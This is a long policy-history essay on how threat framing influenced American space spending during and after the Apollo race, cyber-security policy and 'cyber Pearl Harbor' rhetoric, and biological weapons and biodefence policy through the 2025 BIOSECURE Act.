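Kennedy was less interested in space than his speeches suggested. In March 1961 he put off NASA's request for money to start building the Apollo spacecraft. On 12 April Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth, and a week later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April Kennedy sent his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, a memo asking whether America could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing. If not, he wanted to know of any other project that "promises dramatic results in which we could win".

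The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a Moon landing because both countries would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so the Soviets' existing lead would give them little advantage. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
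| 1958 (NASA's predecessor) | $0.1 billion | 0.1% |
| 1961 | $0.7 billion | 0.9% |
| 1963 | $2.6 billion | 2.3% |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 4.4% |
| 1969 | $4.3 billion | 2.3% |
| 1975 | $3.3 billion | 1.0% |

Kennedy's memo is some of the strongest evidence for the framing view. He took the race as given and looked for an event in it that America could win. If he had wanted science or better missiles, he would have asked a different question. Scientists could learn a lot from cheaper robotic probes, and the giant Saturn V rocket that Apollo needed was useless as a weapon. In a taped White House meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told NASA's administrator, James Webb, that he was "not that interested in space" and could justify the expense only by the contest with the Soviet Union.

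Defenders of the incentive view can reasonably reply that prestige is an interest like any other. Dozens of newly independent countries were watching the two superpowers, and a government that looked backward risked losing allies. Gagarin's flight was also a real change in Soviet conduct, so the case does not isolate the effect of framing. But the prestige of reaching the Moon depended on people seeing the flights as a contest. Eisenhower also knew about the psychological advantage, and he did not think it justified unlimited spending. Incentives probably account for American rockets, spy satellites and some kind of space agency, while the framing accounts for much of Apollo's size and speed and nearly all of the choice of the Moon.

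NASA's spending peaked three years before the Moon landing of July 1969, then fell as the main development work finished and the Vietnam War and new social programmes competed for funds. Once Americans had reached the Moon, it was hard to argue for more spending, and NASA cancelled the last three planned landings.

### Racing and cooperating at once

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in space even while they raced. Less than two weeks after asking Congress to commit to a Moon landing, Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna and suggested that their countries go together, but Khrushchev turned him down. In 1962 the two governments agreed to share weather data from satellites and to map the Earth's magnetic field together. In September 1963 Kennedy repeated the Moon proposal in public, asking the UN General Assembly why the first flight there should be "a matter of national competition".

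Congress had accepted the first argument and did not like the second. That year's spending law forbade NASA to use the money for a joint landing with any other country without Congress's consent. Kennedy was dead by the time the law passed, and we don't know whether the Soviets would have agreed. The episode fits Krebs and Jackson's theory fairly well, since Kennedy had presented Apollo as a contest and could not easily win support for it as a partnership.

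The 1967 Outer Space Treaty was more successful. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened it for signature while both superpowers were still trying to reach the Moon. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit and bars states from claiming the Moon as territory. This suited both superpowers, because neither knew who would arrive first and the treaty limited the harm of losing. In terms of the earlier models, it lowered the stakes without requiring either side to slow down.

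In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit, after engineers from the two countries had spent three years exchanging designs and visiting each other's centres. By then the Moon race was over and both governments wanted better relations, so Apollo-Soyuz, unlike the treaty, shows cooperation after a race rather than during one.

### China and the new Moon race

American law now allows less cooperation with China than NASA had with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, inserted a clause into a spending law that bars the agency from working bilaterally with China or Chinese companies without specific authorisation. The clause, known as the Wolf Amendment, does not cover multilateral work, and Congress has renewed it every year since. Later versions allow exceptions if NASA, after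 consulting the FBI, certifies that a project carries no risk of leaking technology. Wolf's reasons were espionage and human rights, so he framed China more as a threat than as a rival in a race. In September 2025 NASA went further and barred Chinese citizens with American visas from its buildings and networks.

The amendment has clearly changed what NASA does, but its effect on China is doubtful. China has since built its own space station, though it had been planning one since 1992, and it plans a lunar base with Russia.

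The race language returned with Artemis, NASA's programme to put people back on the Moon. In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence said "we're in a space race today, just as we were in the 1960s", and set a 2024 deadline for a landing, which NASA missed. For 2021, NASA asked for $3.3 billion to develop landers, and Congress gave it $850 million.

In September 2025 Senator Cruz held a hearing on why NASA "must thwart China in the space race". Former NASA administrator Jim Bridenstine testified that America was unlikely to get to the Moon before China, which is aiming for 2030. That year the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by about a quarter, from $24.8 billion to $18.8 billion. Most of the cuts would have fallen on science, while human exploration would have received slightly more. The proposal would also have cancelled a planned station in lunar orbit and retired NASA's giant rocket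 after its third flight. Cruz, whose state is home to NASA's Johnson Space Center, helped add nearly $10 billion to that summer's budget law, much of it for that rocket and station. In January 2026 Congress rejected most of the proposed cut and gave NASA $24.4 billion.

The incentive view explains the current return to the Moon better than it explained Apollo. Everyone involved invoked China, which helped to protect existing programmes and the jobs that depend on them but did not lead to spending on Apollo's scale. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a landing by 2028, and in April 2026 the Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the Moon, the first people to make the trip since 1972. But NASA's share of federal spending is still about 0.4%, less than a tenth of what it was in 1966. One likely reason is that Americans won the first race to the Moon, so they are less afraid of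 losing a race to return.

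## What did threat framing do to cyber policy?

American officials warned of a cyber catastrophe for decades, but nobody could show how likely one was because the evidence was hard to get. Photographs of launch sites settled the American argument over the missile gap, but a rival's hackers can't be photographed, and the agencies and companies that know most about computer attacks often have reasons to keep quiet. Attacks have been frequent, but the catastrophe has not happened.

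In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde treated the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as a minor securitizing move, with "no cascading effects on other security issues". Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, replied that the move had since succeeded, citing President Clinton's 1996 commission on critical infrastructure, President Bush's 2003 cyber strategy and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre in Estonia. This is a looser test than the 1998 book's, since commissions and strategy papers are hardly exceptional measures.

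### Three ways of talking about cyber threats

Hansen and Nissenbaum describe three "grammars", or patterns in the way speakers connect a threat to whatever it endangers.

In *hypersecuritization*, speakers link many disasters in one rapid sequence. The scenario in a 1996 RAND exercise included Russians looting Western banks, viruses crashing planes and trains, power failures at airbases and manipulated stock markets. Buzan introduced the term to mean the exaggeration of threats, but Hansen and Nissenbaum drop exaggeration from the definition because calling a threat exaggerated implies that somebody knows its true size. Nuclear strategists could point to Hiroshima, but people who warned about cyberattacks had no such precedent and used Pearl Harbor as an analogy instead. The lack of a precedent left them open to accusations of exaggeration, but it also made it hard for anyone to rule out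 the disaster.

Speakers use *everyday security practices* to tie these disasters to ordinary life. Someone who has had a credit card number stolen may find it easier to believe that Russians could loot a bank. This framing also makes ordinary people partly responsible, because attackers can use an infected home computer without its owner noticing. FBI officials suggested licensing computer owners.

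*Technification* presents cyber security as a matter for experts, with politically neutral aims. It can look like desecuritization because it replaces alarm with engineering, but Hansen and Nissenbaum distinguish the two because technification takes an issue away from the public, while desecuritization returns it to public debate. The experts' authority was not always deserved. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that a 1990s FBI article described a virus called "Clinton" that deleted itself when it could not decide which program to infect. That example and all the others in the article came from a magazine's April Fool's column.

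### Estonia, 2007

Hansen and Nissenbaum test their ideas on the 2007 cyberattacks in Estonia. That spring the government moved a Soviet war memorial from a park in Tallinn to a military cemetery, and many ethnic Russians protested. The police arrested 1,300 people and one person died. Attackers then flooded Estonian websites with traffic and brought down those of the president, parliament, newspapers and the two largest banks. Estonia's defence minister called the attacks "a national security situation", and *The New York Times* called them the first real war in cyberspace.

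Estonia's NATO allies did not agree that the cyberattacks were a war. Estonian officials said they had traced the first attacks to internet addresses in Putin's administration, but Russia replied that anyone could have used those addresses. The next wave came from hijacked computers in about 50 countries. The attackers also left electricity and traffic systems alone. James Lewis, the analyst who doubts that AI is an arms race, dismissed the idea that the attacks had brought Estonia to its knees.

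Hansen and Nissenbaum call this a partly successful securitization. They think 15 years of disaster scenarios had prepared Western audiences to take the attacks seriously. NATO sent experts, adopted a cyber defence policy and backed the new centre in Tallinn, but it did not invoke Article 5, its promise of collective defence. The framing helped Estonia get attention and new offices, which required little of the allies, but not the one exceptional measure that might have committed them to a conflict with Russia.

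### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

In *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), the communication scholars Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton traced the American use of the phrase from 1991 to 2016. It consistently referred to a cyberattack on infrastructure that would do catastrophic physical damage. Government officials were the main people spreading it, often without evidence or any clear idea of who would attack, and journalists repeated it uncritically. Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf* recounts that the CIA's director warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1996, and that a month later the deputy attorney general told senators the country would suffer one "at some point".

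The best-known use of threat framing came in October 2012, when Defense Secretary Leon Panetta spoke to business leaders in New York. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, Panetta (2012) first described real attacks that had kept customers off bank websites and a virus that had wrecked 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. He said intruders had already entered the control systems of some American infrastructure. He then warned that attackers could derail trains full of lethal chemicals and poison cities' water, and called the present "a pre-9/11 moment". The speech is a good example of hypersecuritization, but it was more than scaremongering because it also cited real attacks.

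Panetta wanted Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which would have encouraged companies to share information about threats and set baseline standards for power plants, pipelines and water systems. The bill had already failed in the Senate in August, after business groups lobbied against it as a burden on companies. Five weeks after his speech it failed again, with 51 votes for and 47 against when it needed 60. President Obama ordered officials to write voluntary standards instead. In 2015 Congress passed a law that protected companies from lawsuits if they shared information about threats. Officials had used the same alarming language to argue for both information sharing and security standards, and Congress accepted information sharing, which companies wanted.

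Decades of warnings about hypothetical attacks on infrastructure had not led the United States to impose binding cybersecurity rules on pipelines. It did so in 2021, after criminals hacked the company that ran the Colonial Pipeline and the shutdown left petrol stations across the south-east without fuel.

In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), Lawson and Middleton argue that the Pearl Harbor metaphor did harm. They think constant worry about doomsday made it harder to see what Russia was doing before the 2016 election, when its hackers stole and leaked emails. They quote Lewis, who said that America had built "a cyber Maginot Line" to protect infrastructure and that its opponents simply went around it. But Congress had refused to require much of that protection. Officials could also have prepared badly for 2016 for other reasons, including a reluctance to seem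 partisan. It is easier to show that the metaphor described a different kind of attack than to show that it caused the government to miss the Russian operation.

### Was the threat inflated?

Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, compared the warnings to the case for invading Iraq and to the bomber gap of the 1950s. They accepted that the security risks were real, but objected that the public could not verify claims of impending doom. Their main example was a 2008 report by a think tank's commission on cyber security, which recommended that the government regulate cyberspace and said that America was losing "a battle fought mainly in the shadows". The report listed cases of espionage against government computers, but did not explain why they amounted to a national crisis. It also said that outsiders probed Pentagon computers hundreds of thousands of times a day, a figure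 Panetta later put in the millions. These numbers sound more alarming than they are, because a probe is usually an automated check for an opening and most lead to nothing.

Brito and Watkins also suspected that a "cyber-industrial complex" was creating demand for the products it sold. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, from Princeton's CITP, disputed their conclusions, and later attacks weakened their case somewhat. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours, and in 2017 a Russian attack called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House put NotPetya's damage at $10 billion. These attacks were worse than anything Brito and Watkins could have cited, but far smaller than the ones officials had predicted.

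Sceptics still have to explain why officials kept expecting much worse than what happened. Some may have exaggerated on purpose. Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* describes advocates frustrated by a lack of attention who believed fear would persuade people better than rational argument. Reid's 2019 dissertation suggests that officials could be sincere, because they believe attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and they struggle to tell a rival's offensive operations from its defensive ones. A spy in a power company's network, for example, has the same access as a saboteur who has not yet acted. Both problems make the security dilemma worse.

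### Which came first, the warnings or the attacks?

A film influenced American cyber policy. Fred Kaplan, the journalist who traced the missile-gap figures, describes in his book *Dark Territory* how President Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983. In the film, a teenager hacks into the computer that controls America's nuclear missiles. Reagan asked his most senior general whether this could happen. The general found real weaknesses, and a week later he told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on protecting government computers.

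Later steps mostly followed an incident or a military exercise. Some of the dates below come from U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*.

| Incident or exercise | Response |
|---|---|
| 1988: a student's "worm" program disables thousands of computers | The Pentagon funds the first emergency response team for computer attacks |
| 1997: in an exercise, government hackers break into military networks. 1998: teenagers do so in earnest | The Pentagon sets up a task force for network defence in 1998 |
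| 2007: attacks on Estonia | NATO adopts a cyber defence policy in 2008 |
| 2008: an infected memory stick compromises classified military networks | The defence secretary orders the creation of Cyber Command in 2009 |
| 2016: Russia interferes in the American election | Cyber Command gets new authority and helps to defend the 2018 elections |

The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) also describes awareness of the threat growing gradually through a series of events that began in the late 1980s. None of the real incidents in the table resembled Pearl Harbor, and two were the work of young people showing off. Officials who had heard years of warnings may have taken these incidents as signs of worse to come. Threat language seems to have affected how seriously they took an attack more than when they acted.

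The Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, which Bush launched in January 2008, is the best evidence that the way a threat was described changed a policy decision. According to Kaplan, Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told Bush in May 2007 that the 9/11 attackers could have done more economic damage by corrupting the records of one large bank. Bush's Treasury secretary agreed, and Bush asked for a plan within 30 days. No attack on a bank had prompted the request. But foreign spies had been entering government networks for years, so Bush might eventually have acted even without the comparison. Kaplan also relied on participants who had reason to remember their own advice as decisive.

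The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, put the initiative's proposed budget at around $17 billion. Panetta said in 2012 that the Pentagon was spending more than $3 billion a year on cyber security. For 2026 the Pentagon requested about $15 billion for cyber activities, a category that may be broader than Panetta's. That is less than 2% of its budget, and the growth was steady, without a surge like that of the Apollo years.

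Cyber Command began in May 2010 as a merger of two existing task forces. In 2012 the Pentagon authorised 133 teams for it, with almost 6,200 people, and they reached full strength only in 2018. Every commander has also run the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. This arrangement gave responsibility for much of the country's cyber defence to people whose other job was breaking into networks and who were used to secrecy.

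### Secret plans for ordinary work

The Senate Armed Services Committee complained in 2008 that "virtually everything" about Bush's cybersecurity initiative was highly classified, which prevented public debate about its effects on privacy. Aftergood (2010) reports in *White House Offers Glimpse of Cybersecurity Program* that the administration did not reconsider the secrecy. In March 2010 Obama's officials published a summary of the initiative's 12 parts, but they did not publish the directive behind it, as EPIC noted in *White House Publishes Outline of Cyber Security Policies* (2010). EPIC, a privacy group, had sued for the text, which the government did not release until 2014.

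Much of *The Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative*, a White House summary, describes measures that any large organisation might take to protect its computers. Agencies would reduce their internet connections, install sensors to detect intruders, coordinate their research and train more staff. The summary compared the training plans to the improvement of science teaching in the 1950s, after Sputnik. But some of the work raised serious privacy questions, because the sensors inspected traffic entering and leaving government networks and the NSA would receive some of the alerts.

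The list may also make the initiative look duller than it was. Aftergood notes that the White House did not address offensive operations, and officials would naturally declassify the harmless parts first. Even so, most of these measures needed no emergency powers, and secrecy seems to have done more to prevent scrutiny of them than to protect them from enemies.

### Keeping software flaws secret

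The initiative also led to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies have met since 2010 to decide which software flaws to disclose. An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. The process grew out of the 2008 directive's call for a plan to coordinate offensive capabilities. The public knew almost nothing about it until 2014, when the NSA denied reports that it had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic. The White House then described the process in general terms and said that it favoured disclosure.

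A few years later, someone stole hacking tools from the NSA, including one that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency had kept the flaw secret for years, according to former officials who spoke to *The Washington Post*, and told Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, which locked computers in some 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The NotPetya attack used it a month later. In November 2017, the White House published the rules of the process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, including which agencies take part and what they weigh. In its first public count, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it had kept.

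Defenders of secrecy have some evidence. RAND researchers who studied about 200 secret flaws in 2017 estimated that outsiders would find fewer than 6% of them within a year, so an agency that keeps a flaw secret usually isn't leaving users exposed to other attackers. Other researchers have estimated higher rates, and the Windows case shows that a rival can steal a flaw instead of finding it.

Spy agencies collected such flaws before anyone in Washington spoke of a cyber Pearl Harbor, and would surely do so without the phrase, so threat framing isn't to blame for the practice itself. The framing probably had more effect on who took part in the decision. In a contest with hostile states, it seemed natural for security agencies to weigh the potential harm in private, although much of it would fall on hospitals and shipping companies.

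### Agreements with rivals

Alarm about cyber attacks did not prevent rivals from agreeing on rules. In 2013, less than a year after Panetta's speech, experts from 15 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of 20 countries added 11 voluntary norms. These include not damaging infrastructure that serves another country's public and not attacking its emergency response teams. States should also encourage the responsible reporting of software flaws, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them secret.

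In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets and give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with such theft in 2014, and was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. So American officials had described Chinese hacking as a serious threat and used that framing to get an agreement, which is some evidence that hostile framing does not rule out cooperation.

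Researchers disagreed about whether China kept its word. The security company CrowdStrike reported attempted intrusions at American technology and drug companies within a day of the agreement. FireEye, another security company, followed 72 groups that it linked to China and found that their break-ins had fallen from dozens a month in 2013 to a handful by the spring of 2016. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. FireEye attributed it partly to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and partly to American pressure and public exposure. It also thought the remaining attacks had become more focused, and focused attacks are harder to count. By late 2018, amid a trade war, a senior NSA official said that China was breaking the agreement. The incentive view explains this pattern well, since Chinese hacking fell as the consequences for China grew and recovered when worsening relations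 left it with less to lose.

Military language did cause trouble at the UN in June 2017, when a third group, now of 25 countries, failed to agree on a report. The United States wanted the report to spell out how the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyberattacks. Cuba objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and legitimise the use of force, and Western diplomats said that Russia and China shared its opposition. Washington regarded the laws of war as a restraint, but its opponents thought that applying them would encourage states to treat hacking as war. They may also have disliked rules that would justify American retaliation against them.

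Russia and the United States then sponsored separate UN groups, but in 2021 both groups endorsed the norms of 2015. In July 2025 all the UN's members agreed to set up a permanent forum on the subject, with its first meetings planned for 2026. The norms are still voluntary. In January 2026 the Trump administration left a smaller body, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build up their cyber defences.

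American domestic policy had also moved away from the rhetoric. The 2015 law on sharing information lapsed in September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November. The civilian agency that protects infrastructure from cyberattacks lost about a third of its staff that year, although the threat may have grown. In February 2024, American agencies had reported that hackers working for China had been inside energy, water and transport networks, in some cases for at least five years, and seemed to be preparing to disrupt them in a war. This was closer to what Panetta described than anything Russia did in 2016, but it caused much less alarm.

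## What did threat framing do to biotechnology and biodefence policy?

In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons on national security grounds, which officials usually cite when they want to build or buy something. On 25 November he announced that the United States would never use such weapons, would limit its research to defences such as immunisation, and would dispose of its stocks. The country had started making them in the Second World War, largely because it feared that its enemies already had them.

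### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The review began when Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked the White House in the spring of 1969 to look at the chemical and biological programmes immediately, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Congress and the public were already angry about the programmes because a nerve gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep the year before.

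Laird and his allies thought biological weapons added little to American power, because their effects were slow and hard to predict and nuclear weapons could already deter or answer an attack. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, remembered the president saying that if anyone used germs against America, "we'll nuke 'em". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, added that biological weapons might be cheap, and that a country that had spent a fortune on nuclear weapons had no interest in showing poorer countries a less expensive way to threaten it.

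In the classified order of the same day, *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*, Nixon kept chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if they did. He also exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. The president, the rival and the date were the same for both kinds of weapon, so fear of the Soviet Union cannot explain why he kept chemical weapons and gave up biological ones. The likelier reason is that the armed forces had a use for chemical weapons.

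Nixon also told officials to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and to speak separately of a "Chemical Warfare Program" and a "Biological Research Program". The old term had made the two sound like a single capability that a president would have to keep or give up whole. The new terms came with a new policy, but the policy review came before both.

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in July 1969, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling the weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A Nixon Foundation post, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Byron, 2012), quotes President Nixon telling the Senate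 that the treaty would "enhance the security of the United States and the world community". In private Nixon was dismissive of it. Nobody could check compliance, but he could accept that because he had already decided to do what the treaty required.

### What Moscow believed

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From about 1973, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of officially civilian institutes and factories that also made ordinary medicines. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

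Many people in the Soviet programme thought the Americans were violating the Biological Weapons Convention too. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found that nobody had made weapons there for years. He moved to the United States in 1992. The suspicion had some basis, because the US Army still ran a defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, its former weapons research centre, and outsiders can't easily tell defensive work from offensive work. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had added to the suspicion by using double agents to feed Moscow false hints of a secret American programme. If he is right, American officials helped to create the belief that undermined the treaty.

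Fear of America was one motive for the Soviet programme, and another was to rebuild Soviet biology with military money. The field had fallen far behind after Stalin backed a false theory of heredity. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the programme describes how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that the new genetics had military uses. This is close to Snyder's account of how narrow interests promote threats, except that the programme's backers didn't have to persuade the public, which was never told about it.

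American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could make biological weapons but knew very little about what it had made. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, the Soviet Union blamed bad meat, and American scientists disagreed about whom to believe. Meselson thought the meat explanation plausible. The cause remained in dispute until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible and Meselson's team gathered evidence of a leak from an army plant. American agencies had underestimated the Soviet biological programme, and its full scale became clear only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. Satellites had corrected the agencies' overestimate of Soviet missiles within a few years, but the agencies had no comparable way to check their estimate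 of the biological programme.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, just after the attacks of 11 September, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and two senators. Five people died. That October, the National Security Archive (2001) republished the documents on Nixon's decision and described biological warfare as having become "a real, instead of a potential, threat".

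The table shows how civilian spending changed. Ari Schuler of the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Biosecurity compiled the totals for seven federal departments. The health department's share comes from a White House budget chart, *HHS Biodefense Funding*, and the stockpile figures come from Government Executive's *Efforts to prevent bioterror attacks intensify* (2002).

| Civilian biodefence | Before the letters | Afterwards |
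|---|---|---|
| Seven departments together | $414 million in 2001 | About $7.6 billion in 2005 |
| Health department | $0.3 billion in 2001 | $2.9 billion in 2002, then about $4 billion a year |
| National stockpile of medicines and vaccines | $50 million a year from 1999 | $644 million in 2002 |

The 2005 total seems to include about $2.5 billion for Project BioShield, a multi-year fund for new drugs and vaccines. Without that money, the rise was closer to twelvefold than eighteenfold, which is still far steeper than anything in cyber policy.

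Most US federal spending on countering biological weapons went on preparing to cope with an attack. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours more cooperation with other countries, less than 2% of this spending since 2001 went on stopping anyone from developing or acquiring the weapons. The choice of threat also affected what the Strategic National Stockpile bought. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget had gone on one company's anthrax vaccines. When Covid-19 arrived, the stockpile was short of masks.

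The FBI eventually concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the government responded to an attack from inside its biodefence programme by expanding that programme. Keith Rhodes, chief technologist at Congress's audit office, told a hearing in October 2007 that "we are at greater risk today" of an epidemic, because there were so many more laboratories and so little oversight of them, Scientific American reported. No federal agency was responsible for counting the laboratories.

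### Why the Pentagon had looked away

The attack easily explains the jump in spending, but it is harder to explain why the government had spent so little before, when it had known about Iraqi and Soviet biological weapons for years. In *American Biodefense* (2014), the political scientist Frank Smith blames military ideas. He argues that American officers understood war through a "kinetic frame", in which weapons are things that hit or explode. Disease did not fit this frame, so the services paid little attention to it, or treated it as a variant of chemical warfare and assumed that the same equipment would work for both. In 1991 they sent troops to fight Iraq with too little vaccine and hardly any means of detecting a biological attack.

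Smith uses this history to argue against two explanations of policy, that threats drive it and that budgets do. The Pentagon did not prepare against an enemy it believed had these weapons, as the first would predict, and the services did not use the threat to ask for more money, as the second would. Civilian health officials, who saw disease as their business, took the lead. President Clinton had already started the stockpile after reading a novel about a biological attack, which alarmed him much as *WarGames* had alarmed Reagan.

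The argument explains the neglect of biodefence, and which department got the money, better than it explains when the money came, since no new idea emerged in the autumn of 2001. It also suggests a limit on securitization theory, because the military services had accepted for decades that biological weapons were a threat and still did very little about them.

### Defences that looked like weapons

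Since 1995 negotiators in Geneva had been working on a protocol to the convention that would have made countries declare relevant sites and accept visits from inspectors. The Bush administration rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator said that visits would not catch cheats, who could hide behind legitimate work, and would expose companies' trade secrets and American defence research. The first letters came eight weeks later, so they cannot have caused that decision. They might have reversed it by making a ban on these weapons look more valuable, but in December the administration asked to end the negotiators' mandate and the conference broke up.

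On 4 September *The New York Times* had disclosed some of the defence research, which began under Clinton. American agencies had copied a Soviet weapon to study it and had tested whether terrorists could set up a production site unnoticed. They also planned to recreate a germ that Russian scientists had described. Officials said all of this was defensive work, which the convention permits. But they had not mentioned the projects in the annual declarations that members exchange to build trust. Arms control specialists pointed out that Washington would have been alarmed to find Iran doing the same.

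The security dilemma is unusually bad in biodefence, because a government has to understand a weapon to defend against it. Secrecy makes the dilemma worse. In the 1970s Moscow wrongly suspected an offensive programme at Fort Detrick, and by hiding its later biodefence projects Washington gave suspicious governments better evidence of one than the Soviet Union ever had.

Nobody knows whether the protocol would have worked. Russia let American and British experts visit some of its sites in the early 1990s, but never its military ones. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, and both the United States and Russia destroyed the stocks they had declared under it. Yet Russian agents used a nerve agent in England in 2018, so inspections did not end Russian cheating. In September 2025, two months after promising "global dominance" in AI, President Trump told the UN General Assembly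 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the biological convention with an AI verification system.

### A race for biotechnology

Biotechnology got its own version of the AI race in April 2025. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), much like the earlier commission on AI, through the defence act for 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, 2025). NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) warned that China was "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" and that the United States had three years to respond. A little over a year earlier, the commissioners had thought the United States was still ahead.

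The commission opened with an invented story in which researchers in Shanghai find a cure for cancer, China withholds it during a crisis over Taiwan, and Americans protest to demand that their government abandon the island. It later raised the prospect of genetically enhanced Chinese soldiers and said that countries that win the innovation race "tend to win actual wars, too". Hansen and Nissenbaum call this hypersecuritization. The more ordinary evidence is stronger. In a 2024 trade survey, 79% of American biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese firms for at least part of their manufacturing, and China had recently cut off exports of two metals used in chips.

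The commissioners wanted to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down". They asked for at least $15 billion over five years to draw private money into the industry, a coordinating office in the White House, and a ban on certain Chinese suppliers in government work. They also proposed working with other countries, "including China where prudent", on biosafety standards, which they thought could reduce future biological threats "regardless of their origin". Despite the report's hostility to China elsewhere, this proposal framed the threat as a danger rather than an enemy.

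### What Congress enacted

NSCEB (2026) counted 25 of its 49 recommendations as law by August 2026, "either in full or in part". The largest group came with the defence act for fiscal year 2026, in which *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA* (Giordano, 2025) counts 17 new biotechnology provisions. The commission was assessing its own recommendations, and its count gives a small study the same weight as a large programme.

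The best-known provisions are the BIOSECURE Act, which Trump signed as part of the same law on 18 December 2025. The act bars federal agencies from buying from "biotechnology companies of concern", contracting with firms that would use those companies' products on government work, or letting grant money reach them, according to Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law Limiting Grants With Biotechnology Companies of Concern*. An earlier bill failed in the previous Congress, partly over whether the targeted companies would get due process, Morrison Foerster (2025) reports. The version that passed names no companies. Hogan Lovells' *BIOSECURE Act enacted to restrict U.S. transactions with "companies of concern"* notes that the act also excludes payments under Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, and gives existing contracts with companies listed later five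 years' grace. The White House budget office must publish its first list within a year of the signing, according to Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions* (2025).

The government then moved to restrict investment. Owens and Bettelheim (2026) report in *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* that in October 2026 the Treasury proposed a rule to screen or ban some American deals with Chinese life sciences companies, putting biotechnology in the same category as chips, AI and quantum computing. Western drug companies have invested tens of billions of dollars in such firms. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026) as a way to bring drug manufacturing back to the United States and fill empty American laboratories, a case based on jobs and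 supply as much as security.

The more expensive half of the programme has made less progress. By June 2026 the United States still had no national biotechnology strategy, and the investment fund and the main bills on biological data had been introduced but not passed, according to NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* (2026). The largest sum it lists, $400 million for a network of pilot factories, dates from 2023 and 2024, before the commission published its report, and none of the three factories announced was running. NSCEB's list of amendments shows that supporters were still trying that summer to add the coordinating office to the next defence bill. The White House also proposed cutting the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research.

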